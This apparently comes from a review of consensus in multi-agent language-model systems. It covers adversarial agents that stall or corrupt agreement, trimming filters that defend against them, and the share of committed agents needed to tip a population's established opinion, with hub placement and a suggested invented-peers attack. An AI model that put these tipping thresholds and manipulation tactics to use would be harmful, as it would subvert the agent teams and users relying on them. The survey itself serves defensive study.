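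Adversaries can corrupt a decision without delaying it when the procedure and their goal are different. Lee and colleagues connected four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a far stronger model than those in the number games, to three adversaries that gave wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and claimed full confidence. The experiment used the confidence-weighting method of Zheng and colleagues. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% before the exchange to 10% after it. The finding that adversaries mostly cause stalling therefore applies to teams that must vote to stop and whose adversaries want to keep them from stopping.

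### Warning agents about adversaries

In Berdoz and colleagues' games without adversaries, Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus 59.1% of the time when its instructions said that adversaries might be present. When the instructions did not say this, it reached valid consensus in 75.4% of games and took about half as long to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues describe the gap of 16 percentage points as the effect of merely mentioning adversaries, but their experiment compares a warning with an assurance. The second set of instructions states that there are no malicious agents and says of the others, "trust them!" No version left the subject out, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the warning doing harm and how much from the assurance helping. The task differs as well. An agent with the assurance only has to check that all the numbers match, whereas a warned agent has to decide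 whose numbers count.

El Mir and colleagues found a similar effect when they restricted which messages each agent could see. Knowing about the restriction reduced cooperation much more than the restriction itself did. In a ring, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. In a star, one agent saw everything and the others saw only that agent's messages. When the agents knew about the restriction, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds in the ring and in none in the star. When they did not know, all four cooperated in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star.

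Part of this gap comes from other changes in the wording. The instructions that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players, so an agent might not have realised that anyone was missing. Even with no restriction, cooperation was 70% under the first wording and 100% under the second.

Other information about team members can have the same effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told agents which model family each of the others belonged to. The teams of nine to twenty-five agents split into factions by model family, although the task did not reward this. The factions followed the labels even when the labels were false or arbitrary, and disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

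Warning agents about adversaries thus harms teams that have none, and Berdoz and colleagues do not report whether it helps teams that do. A designer who expects adversaries could instead build protection into the software that carries the agents' messages, leaving their instructions unchanged.

### Agreement without a vote

Anand and Pappas removed the stopping vote. Their agents send only a number, with no justification, and see only the numbers from the previous round. The game runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the team succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end. Any failure must therefore come from the numbers the agents send.

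Their teams had 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than either Qwen3 model. With B adversaries the team has 15 + B members, so the condition N ≥ 3B + 1 holds for up to seven adversaries. Even with six adversaries, however, none of the ten games at each length (10, 20 and 30 rounds) ended in agreement. Without adversaries, 60% to 90% of games did, depending on the run and the settings.

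Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, markedly affected agreement. With two adversaries, the teams agreed in eight games out of ten at a temperature of 0.3, in one at 0.5 and in none at 0.7. Ten games are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but it makes sense that agreement fell as temperature rose. All 15 agents must give the same number in the last round, and if each has a 2% chance of giving a different one by mistake, a team that has already settled will fail about a quarter of the time.

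Agreement rates are higher under a more lenient test. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) stopped the game as soon as the honest agents held the same number, even momentarily. Each team had only three honest agents, one of them instructed to be stubborn, and chose a number between 0 and 20. With no adversary, six models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families agreed within ten rounds in 77% to 97% of games. Mistral-7B, which is smaller and older than Qwen3-14B, reached 94%. A low score in the game of Berdoz and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot agree on a number.

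Yet some models fail to agree even without a vote or an adversary. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in that study, agreed in only 46% of the three-agent games. Ju and colleagues also tested it in teams of eight, with a ninth, neutral agent whose number did not count. These teams agreed in 33% of games within ten rounds and in 55% within fifty.

One possible cause is that all agents move at the same time. If two agents hold 10 and 30 and each adopts the other's number to be helpful, they swap numbers and still disagree. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a related problem in a game where the players' numbers must add up to a hidden target. Groups of language models often overreacted to feedback and swung back and forth around the target, whereas groups of people made smaller and smaller corrections. Both models and people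 did worse in larger groups.

### Trimming filters around language models

Anand and Pappas then added a trimming filter, which ordinary software applies to the previous round's numbers before they reach the language model. The model can still propose any number. With this filter, agreement rose to almost 100%.

The filter also worked when it assumed too many adversaries. When it removed six numbers from each end, teams reached agreement in all ten games with no adversaries, all ten with two and all ten with four. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively. With no adversaries, this setting removes twelve honest numbers and leaves an agent with at most three. Agreement still rose from 60% to 100%, probably because the agents found it easier to settle when they all saw nearly the same few numbers from the middle of the range.

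The filter kept working beyond seven adversaries because their instructions did not mention the filter and led them towards extreme numbers. For example, if there are nine adversaries (f = 9/24 = 0.38), five near the top and four near the bottom, the filter removes nine numbers from each end. As long as the adversaries' numbers are the most extreme, this removes all nine of them and nine honest ones, leaving six honest numbers.

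These adversaries also could not send different numbers to different agents, which is the ability that makes the one-third bound necessary. If all agents have the same list of numbers and adopt its median, they agree after one round, and the median lies within the honest range as long as honest agents are in the majority. A simple procedure can therefore tolerate such adversaries even when they make up almost half of the agents. The language models had no fixed rule like this, but the filter made them behave almost as if they did.

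The experiment did not include two kinds of adversary that could be more effective. As Anand and Pappas acknowledge, numbers inside the honest range would get past the filter, and an adversary that changed its number every round could keep the honest agents moving toward its latest one. Byzantine agents could instead prevent agreement by sending different numbers to different honest agents, as in the example of two faulty agents among five.

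Ju and colleagues tried the same filter on their three-agent teams running Qwen3.5-9B, with one adversary (f = 0.25). The filter removed one number from each end, leaving each honest agent with one number besides its own. Agreement rose from 30% to 66% against an adversary that chose at random, from 24% to 37% against one that always went to the far end of the scale, and from 32% to 47% against a language model instructed to disrupt. Against an adversary trained to disrupt, agreement was only 23% even with the filter.

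The result for the far end of the scale is the most surprising. The filter should remove this kind of adversary, yet the honest agents still failed to agree in most games. In a team this small, the filter discards half of the honest numbers an agent would otherwise see, and one of the three agents had instructions to be stubborn. The near-perfect record in Anand and Pappas's experiment may therefore be partly due to its larger team and its instructions to move towards the bulk of the other numbers.

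Anand and Pappas also tested a network with missing links, which met the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four adversaries but not five. Agreement was frequent up to four and declined after that, roughly as the theory would suggest. But agents without the filter already showed this pattern, and adding it helped little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many links, which gave the honest majority enough influence without a filter. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the fully linked network has even more links and its unfiltered agents did badly. Perhaps agents with fewer neighbours cope better because they have fewer numbers to read, but nobody has tested this.

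### Filters for answers

Most teams have to agree on an answer or a plan, which software cannot sort from lowest to highest. Lee and colleagues adapted trimming to this case in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent uses its own model to give its own answer and every answer it receives a score from 0 to 1. It discards the worst of the answers that scored below its own, up to a set number, then reads the rest and revises its answer. The agent ignores any confidence that senders claim, so an adversary gains nothing by exaggerating it.

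In the test with four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries (43% of the team), the honest agents' accuracy after six rounds was 93% with the filter and 10% with confidence weighting. The filter could withstand that many adversaries because a strong model can check a mathematical answer itself. In Ju and colleagues' number game, a model has no way to tell a good number from a bad one. When they adapted the filter to that game, it lowered agreement from 46% to 25% even without an adversary.

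The GPT-5.6-sol agents had answered every problem correctly before the exchange, so even with the filter they would have done better alone. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which repeated answers from a weaker model. They warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) assigns the scoring to a separate group of agents. It combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. False scores cannot move this point very far as long as a majority of the scoring agents are honest. The method also avoids relying on a leader, because a series of adversarial leaders can delay a decision for many rounds.

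Teams also need a rule for when to accept an answer. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that a majority may not last. In their example, two of three agents answer 17 and one correctly answers 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one of the two switches to 13, which then has the majority. A team that stopped at the first majority would have accepted the wrong answer. How often agents change their answers depends on the model. After seeing other agents' answers to 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer 64 times and DeepSeek-R1 only once.

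Ruan and colleagues' system accepts an answer only when enough agents have supported it for a set number of rounds. It does not wait for slow agents, which made it up to 20 times faster than existing methods in their tests. Not waiting also reduces stalling, but only when faulty agents go silent. The method assumes that all other agents follow the procedure and improve their answers when they see better ones, so it has no defence against a persuasive agent that is wrong.

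### Stronger models and joint plans

No published study appears to have repeated either number game with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test with stronger models is *AgentsNet*, in which Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked teams of 4 to 16 agents, none of them adversarial, to agree on 0 or 1. The agents could write only to their neighbours in a network. They had slightly more than twice the number of rounds needed for information to cross the network, and gave their final answers without voting on when to stop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67% of the time.

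| Study | Model | Honest agents | What counts as success | Success without adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4–16 | vote to stop, shared starting number | 16% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 4–16 | vote to stop, shared starting number | 67% |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | same number in the last round | 60–90% |
| Ju and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | same number in any of ten rounds | 46% |
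| Ju and colleagues | six other models | 3 | same number in any of ten rounds | 77–97% |
| Grötschla and colleagues | ten models | 4–16 | same choice of 0 or 1 at the end | 67–100% |

The high scores in *AgentsNet* do not show how these models would do in the number games, because choosing between two values is easier than choosing among 51. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in the small teams but almost never in teams of 100. *AgentsNet* also reports that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network. This trust helps an honest team agree quickly, but it would also make an adversary's work easier.

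Plans often require agents to choose different things, which is harder than choosing the same thing. In another *AgentsNet* task, each agent had to join a group that none of its neighbours had joined. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of these problems, although it almost always succeeded when agents had to choose a common value. Agents did better in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), where teams divided up a set of goals. When two or more agents wanted the same goal, each decided separately who should have it. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of these conflicts.

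Newer or larger models are not always better at coordinating. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) measured how often agents sharing a memory store began to coordinate without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, but the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. These figures are weak evidence about ability, because an agent that does not coordinate unasked may still do so when told to. They do suggest that a result from a number game with one model may not carry over to another, even one from the same company.

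## How a fixed minority overturns an established agreement

Teams in the number games start out divided and have to find a common value. Other studies start with a population that already agrees, then add committed agents that promote something else in every exchange. When agents repeatedly average their values, a single committed agent wins by drawing the others a little closer to its own value each round. Agents that choose between separate options, such as words, can't shift gradually like this. An agent that tries a new word while everyone around it still uses the old one usually goes back. A committed minority therefore changes almost nothing until it reaches a certain size, when a few more agents can be enough to overturn the agreement completely.

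### The naming game

Physicists study this effect with the naming game, a model of how a population without a leader comes to share a word. Each agent keeps a list of names. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker picks a name at random from its list and says it to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise the listener adds the name to its list.

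*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a two-name version of the naming game. All ordinary agents start with B, and the committed agents always hold A. When a committed agent speaks to an agent that holds only B, the listener ends up with both names. If it hears B next, it returns to B alone. It switches to A alone only if it first has a successful exchange of A, such as hearing A a second time.

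For a very large population, Xie and colleagues tracked the share of agents that hold only A (n_A), only B (n_B) or both (n_AB). With f as the committed share, these change as follows:

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2) f n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − f n_B.

The first term in each line covers meetings between an A-holder and a B-holder, which leave the listener with both names. The middle terms cover meetings involving agents with both names. The last terms cover meetings with committed agents, who turn B-holders into holders of both names and holders of both into A-holders.

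With 5% of the population committed to A, these equations settle at a point where 89% of all agents hold only B, 6% hold both names and 1% have converted to A. An agent with both names hears B about 91% of the time, so it usually soon goes back to holding only B. As the committed share grows, the share holding only B falls gradually to 65%, then drops to zero when the committed share reaches 9.8%. Just before the drop, A makes up about 27% of everything the agents say, almost three times the committed agents' share of the population, because converts and agents with both names also say it. Past that point, each new convert makes the next conversion easier, until everyone holds A.

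In a population of limited size, a run of lucky exchanges can let the minority win even when it is below the 9.8% threshold. Xie and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount. In a large population, the tipping point in this model therefore separates a fast takeover from one too slow for anyone to observe.

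The 10% figure also assumes that committed agents speak no more often than anyone else. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) made some agents more likely to communicate than others. When the most active agents were the committed ones, a minority about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one could overturn the agreement.

### The 25% threshold in groups of people

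Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited ten online groups of about 20 participants. In each round, two participants saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began to push for a change by always using the same alternative name.

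Centola and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups, let any two members of a group meet, and varied the share of confederates between groups. Minorities of about 25% or more consistently overturned the established name, and smaller ones failed. The 25% figure is approximate because one extra confederate changes the share by four or five percentage points in a group of this size, and only a few of the ten groups were close to the threshold.

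Memory is one reason why people might be harder to tip than the agents in the naming game, who can drop an old name after a single exchange. Suppose that each ordinary agent remembers the last three names its partners used and picks the more common one. If the new name makes up a share a of all names in use, the agent picks it with probability 3a² − 2a³. The population can then stay at a only if

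a = f + (1 − f)(3a² − 2a³).

When f is above 1/9, or 11%, the only solution is a = 1, meaning everyone has switched. The same calculation gives a threshold of 17% for agents that remember five names and 24% for agents that remember eleven. The last figure is close to the human result, though people may not weigh their memories this way. A long memory protects the established name because a few recent encounters with the new one cannot outweigh the earlier ones.

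The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also varies outside experiments. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites theoretical thresholds between 10% and 40%. Observational studies cited in the same paper put the figure at 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and at as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and social practice.

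### Language models that favour one name

Ashery and colleagues then played the naming game with populations of language models. At each step, two agents each chose a name without seeing the other's choice, and each gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. An agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and its score. The agent was not told that it belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the population. Even so, populations of 24 agents with ten names to choose from settled on a single name. With Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took no more than 15 rounds, where a round is 24 encounters. Llama-2-70B, the oldest model, took longer.

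The populations settled on some names more often than others. When there were only two names, Q and M, a Llama-3.1-70B agent with an empty memory chose M 51% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, but by the third encounter agents chose M 56% of the time. Part of the reason is that they responded differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Each successful match on M then made further matches on M more likely, and the population drifted towards it. Ashery and colleagues call the favoured name the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

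To measure the tipping point, they filled every agent's memory with one of the two names, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. The committed agents won if, within 30 rounds, 95% of recent encounters ended in a match. The share needed ranged from 2% in a population of Llama-3-70B agents to 67%, a majority, with Llama-2-70B. Displacing the strong convention always took more committed agents than displacing the weak one. With Llama-3.1-70B, the weak convention collapsed without any committed agents.

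Agents that followed the more common name in their last five encounters would switch names once the minority reached about 17%, whichever name came first. The spread from 2% to 67% therefore comes largely from the models' own leanings. The 2% figure, for Llama-3-70B, represents a single agent in a group of 48, tested with a memory of three encounters. The 67% figure, for Llama-2-70B, depends on the test's limit of 30 rounds. That model was slow to reach agreement even without opposition, so a smaller minority could well have won in a longer test.

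Whether a committed minority overturns a convention can depend on how long a simulation runs. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) used a simulation without language models, in which committed agents moved around a network of agents that followed the local majority. They set out to find the share of committed agents needed for tipping, but in many configurations the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough. So they measured how long takeovers took instead, and found that movement by the committed agents sped them up most, while memory slowed them down.

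### Larger groups and the favoured name

A population's size affects how firmly the favoured name takes hold. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the same game with QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, using pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "straight" and "gay". To simulate populations too large to run directly, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. The simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities.

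Interaction often strengthened a preference that single agents already had, but it could also reverse a preference or create one where there was none. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". Given the words "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same leaning, but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

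Small populations sometimes settled on the weak word by chance, but large ones almost never did. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. In a small group, a few early matches on either word can decide the outcome before the models' leanings have much effect. In a large group, these chance matches cancel out. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words with Llama to about 10,000 for another pair with QwQ-32B.

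Flint and colleagues' equations for very large populations help explain the earlier tipping results, although they did not add committed agents. For most models and word pairs, the strong convention is stable, while the weak one may or may not be. If the weak convention is unstable, the slightest deviation grows until the population has left it, as happened in the Llama-3.1-70B populations that switched on their own. If both are stable, a population that already uses the weak word will keep it until something, such as a committed minority, pushes the population far enough away from it. In a few cases neither convention was stable, and large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" never settled.

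### Conformity and bias

De Marzo and colleagues reduced the question to two numbers per model and topic. Their agents have no memory. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents' current opinions and replies with the opinion it supports. There are two options, A and B, and the state of the population is

m = (N_A − N_B)/N,

where N_A and N_B count the supporters of each. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if they are evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A closely follows

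P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, which is how strongly an agent responds to the majority. The number h measures bias towards A, or towards B if it is negative. With no bias and β = 2, an agent that sees 75% support for A (m = 0.5) chooses A 88% of the time. With β = 1, it does so 73% of the time, slightly less often than the agents it is looking at.

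That difference decides whether the population can hold an agreement. An agent that has just updated counts as +1 with probability P and as −1 otherwise, so on average it contributes 2P − 1 = tanh[β(m + h)]. The population stays where it is when this average equals the current state:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Near an even split with no bias, the right-hand side is roughly βm. If β is below 1, agents respond to any lead with a smaller one, and the lead dies away. If β is above 1, they respond with a larger one, and the lead grows until the curve flattens. Support for the leading option settles at 93% when β = 1.5 and 98% when β = 2. Because nothing favours either option, the population can settle on A or B, and will stay there. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, whose atoms can line up in either direction.

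A bias towards A weakens the agreement on B, and a strong enough bias removes it. This happens when the curve only just touches the line where both sides of the equation are equal. At that point the curve's slope, β(1 − m²), is exactly 1, so m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation gives the condition for two stable states:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The limit is 0.138 for β = 1.5 and 0.266 for β = 2. This means that if β = 1.5, a population can stay stuck on the option its agents like less as long as each agent would choose its favourite less than 60% of the time when the others are evenly divided. This threshold rises to 74% for β = 2 and 93% for β = 3.

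### The number of committed agents needed

Now suppose that the population has settled on B and that committed agents arrive to promote A. If z is the ratio of committed to ordinary agents, an ordinary agent sees the mixture

M = (m + z)/(1 + z),

and responds to M as it would otherwise respond to m. The population is at rest when m = tanh[β(M + h)], or, written in terms of M alone,

(1 + z)M − z = tanh[β(M + h)].

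Adding committed agents weakens support for B gradually until the resting point near B disappears. As before, this happens when the two sides of the equation only just touch, so their slopes are equal. Without bias, let t be B's remaining lead among the ordinary agents at that moment, so that m = −t. The two conditions then become

1 + z = β(1 − t²) and z = t − (1 − t²) artanh t.

For β = 1.5, t = 0.52 and the critical ratio of committed to ordinary agents is z = 0.098. Support for B among the ordinary agents falls from 93% to 76% as the ratio approaches this value, and then collapses. Five committed agents are enough to overturn the agreement on B among 50 ordinary agents. For β = 2, the critical ratio is 0.189, so it takes ten.

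| Conformity β | Support for the established option before the attack | Largest bias h that allows two stable states | Critical ratio z without bias | Same threshold as a share f | Committed agents needed beside 50 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.434 | 0.321 | 0.243 | 17 |

These thresholds happen to span the 10% of the naming game and the 25% of the human groups, but they come from a different rule, because the agents here see everyone at once instead of hearing one speaker at a time, as in the naming game. If conformity were extremely strong, each agent would follow any visible majority, and the committed agents would have to outnumber the rest.

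### Why some populations recover

De Marzo and colleagues tested what happens when the committed agents leave. They used 50 ordinary agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. On one topic, the agents had settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers added 35 committed agents that supported "biological sex classification", waited until the population switched, and then removed them. The population did not switch back. On another topic, they added 225 committed agents that supported fossil fuels to a population that supported renewable energy. The population returned to renewable energy after these agents left.

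The second population recovered from more than six times as many committed agents, so their number cannot explain the difference. The outcome depends on whether the new opinion can sustain itself. The model's bias towards renewable energy was too strong for an agreement on fossil fuels to be stable, so the committed agents could hold the population there only while they were present. On the other topic, the bias was weak enough for both agreements to be stable. Once the committed agents had moved the population to the new agreement, the ordinary agents kept each other there.

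With 50 agents, β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.1 towards A, each agent would choose A 60% of the time if the others were evenly split. If the population has settled on A, the equations predict that it takes 15 committed agents to push it to B. It then stays at B when they leave, and six committed agents promoting A are enough to bring it back. With a bias of 0.3, an agent facing an even split would choose A 77% of the time. Pushing the population from A to B then takes 27 committed agents, and it returns to A by itself as soon as they leave.

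Stronger conformity raises the number of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement in either direction. This protects an agreement on the option the agents prefer from a small group of saboteurs, but it also prevents a small group of correctors from overturning an agreement on the option they like less. Stronger conformity also widens the range of biases under which the worse agreement can survive at all. Designers who make agents more responsive to each other therefore protect the team against attack but make recovery from a successful attack slower or harder.

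Bias makes agreement on the preferred option harder to overturn and agreement on the other option easier to escape. This helps only if the preference is sound, which the model does not represent. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is a good one. A population that settled on a mistaken preference shared by its agents would therefore count as aligned, and it would drift back to the mistake whenever the correctors left. The populations of Magistrali and Shani also drifted back, which fits a strong bias, although that study did not measure bias.

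After the switch, questioning any agent alone would not reveal the attack, because the agents remember nothing and each still gives its usual answer. The attack's effect carries over from one update to the next only through the list of current opinions. De Marzo and colleagues add that an attacker may not need a population, because showing a single agent a list of invented peers could have the same effect.

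### Tests on nine models and a hundred topics

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, but six were harmless, such as pizza versus pasta. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, and the most recent were small commercial versions such as GPT-5 mini. The models that could reason at length before answering did so as little as possible or not at all. The S-shaped curve fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair.

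The equations predicted that both agreements would be stable for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To test this, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started populations with 95% of the agents on the option that the model was less likely to choose. Populations mostly stayed there if the equations predicted a stable agreement on that option, and mostly moved to the other option if not. The predicted tipping points also tracked those observed when the researchers gradually raised and lowered the number of committed agents.

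In some cases, committed agents making up less than 10% of a population of 50 or more were enough to overturn its agreement. Near the boundary, chance affected which side won. When populations of Gemma 3 27B started with 70% of the agents against gender self-identification, some runs ended with everyone against it and others with everyone for it. When 90% started against it, nearly every run stayed against it.

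Changing the wording of the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but shifted β and h somewhat, so the same topic could have two stable agreements under one wording and only one under another. Larger models in a family also tended to conform more than smaller ones, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. De Marzo and colleagues therefore expect the problem to worsen as models improve. Three pairs of models that answered without reasoning are weak evidence for that prediction, and the strongest models of late 2026 might respond to a list of opinions quite differently.

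The evidence on group size is mixed too. For three models, in groups of 20 to 500, De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity held steady or grew with group size, while bias tended to shrink. Both patterns would make large populations more likely to stay stuck in an established agreement. The earlier study *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which used arbitrary options, found instead that each model's agents stopped reaching agreement above a critical group size. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, puts that limit at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and perhaps 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

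Each agent in that study had to read the whole list of choices, and a weaker model may lose track of which option leads when the list is long. Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time, which may be why the populations of Flint and colleagues became more predictable as they grew and, in most cases, had no such size limit. How agents receive information therefore seems to matter as much as how many there are. A population above its critical size would not reach an agreement for an attacker to overturn.

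### Two options, no memory and no arguments

The prompt that De Marzo and colleagues used may make agreement look more stable than it is. Each agent sees the other agents' names and opinions and is asked which opinion it wants to support, but the prompt does not list the two options separately. Once everyone else supports fossil fuels, the words "renewable energy" no longer appear in the prompt, so an agent can choose renewable energy only if the model produces the phrase unaided. Listing both options every time would show how much of the stability comes from conformity and how much from the missing alternative.

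The agents also do not see their own previous opinion. If they did, they might defend it, which would slow both an attack and a recovery. The naming-game agents of Ashery and colleagues do have a memory, and they could also tip. But the equations for β and h apply only to agents that respond to the present state of the population, and describing a model with a long record of past exchanges would take more than two numbers.

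With only two options, every agent that leaves one must join the other. If there were a third, committed agents might break up an agreement without winning converts, and the population could settle on an option that nobody had promoted. Ashery and colleagues showed that language models can agree on one name from a pool of ten or more, but they too used only two names when they measured tipping points.

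The largest difference between these models and a working team is that the models' agents exchange no reasons. A committed agent in these experiments influences others only by adding to the count for its option. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave a short justification with their choice, and group size had much the same effect as before. However, that version had no committed agents, and its options had no right answer.

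When a question has a correct answer, the reasons agents give may affect whether a minority prevails. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports on more than 10,000 communities of language-model agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. A physics model of the same family predicted how individual agents' opinions would develop. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and discussion improved accuracy. On political statements, which had no checkable answer, discussion often moved the group's opinion to the political right. A committed agent that promotes a wrong answer to a mathematics question may therefore need more allies than the thresholds for names and opinions suggest, unless it also argues well.

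## How connections and position change the threshold

In the experiments on overturning an agreement, any agent could meet any other, or each agent saw everyone's opinion at once. Working teams are often connected less evenly. For example, a coordinator may exchange messages with all the other agents, while they write only to the coordinator. A committed agent in the coordinator's position would reach far more of the team than one at the edge, so the share of committed agents may not be enough to predict the outcome. Two studies from October 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much such connections matter.

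An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is directly linked to. A hub is an agent with a degree far above average. In a random regular network, every agent has the same degree, but its links go to randomly chosen agents.

### Committed agents at the hubs

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues ran the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents chose words according to probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, rather than by running the models live.

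The study compared fully connected populations with three networks in which every agent had at least four links. The most uneven network averaged 8.6 links per agent, but half of its agents had only four or five, while the top 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The second network was more even and averaged 4.8 links per agent. The third was a random regular network in which every agent had exactly four links.

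Passaro and colleagues measured the tipping point by starting 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and having the committed agents promote the other. On the most uneven network, the median tipping point was 3% of the population with the committed agents at the hubs, 16% with them at random positions and 35% with them at the positions with the fewest links. In every condition tested, the tipping point was no higher with committed agents at hubs than at random positions, and no higher at random positions than at those with the fewest links.

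Hubs have this effect largely because they take part in more exchanges. At each step, the simulation picks a random link, and the two agents it joins exchange words. A hub with 48 links therefore speaks twelve times as often as an agent with four. Each link has two ends, so the committed agents' share of the talking equals their share of all link ends. Passaro and colleagues do not report this share, but they describe the networks in enough detail to estimate it.

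| Network | Position of the committed agents | Median tipping point (share of agents) | Estimated share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uneven | hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Most uneven | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Most uneven | low-degree | 34.9% | 17% |
| More even | hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| More even | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| More even | low-degree | 15.4% | 13% |

On each network, the committed agents needed about the same share of speaking turns regardless of their position. The medians combine four models and many word pairs, so the match may not hold for every model or pair. But it is consistent with Mistry and colleagues' finding that a much smaller minority can win if its members are the most active. It also suggests that the hubs' advantage depends on how a team schedules its messages. If the simulation picked a random agent first and then one of its neighbours, an average hub would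 speak about five times as often as a low-degree agent, instead of thirteen times as often. Passaro and colleagues used that rule to study how quickly agents reach consensus, but not to measure tipping points.

Placing committed agents at the hubs does not overcome a model's very strong preference for one word. For three word pairs, QwQ-32B populations kept their word until about 98% of agents were committed to the other, even when the hubs were committed first. Some Llama populations, by contrast, abandoned their word with no committed agents. The choice of model and words can therefore matter more than the position of the committed agents.

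### Fewer links, slower agreement and lower thresholds

Populations with few links usually took longer to agree. With QwQ-32B, consensus on a random regular network with four links per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in a fully connected population, depending on the word pair. With sixteen links per agent, it took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also agreed more slowly on sparse networks, but Llama showed no consistent pattern, and for three word pairs it agreed faster on sparser networks.

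Part of the delay comes from neighbours who settle on the losing word together and keep reinforcing each other. Passaro and colleagues tested this on the most uneven network by reshuffling all the links before every exchange, while keeping each agent's number of links the same. In the ten slowest cases, reshuffling cut the time to consensus by 45%.

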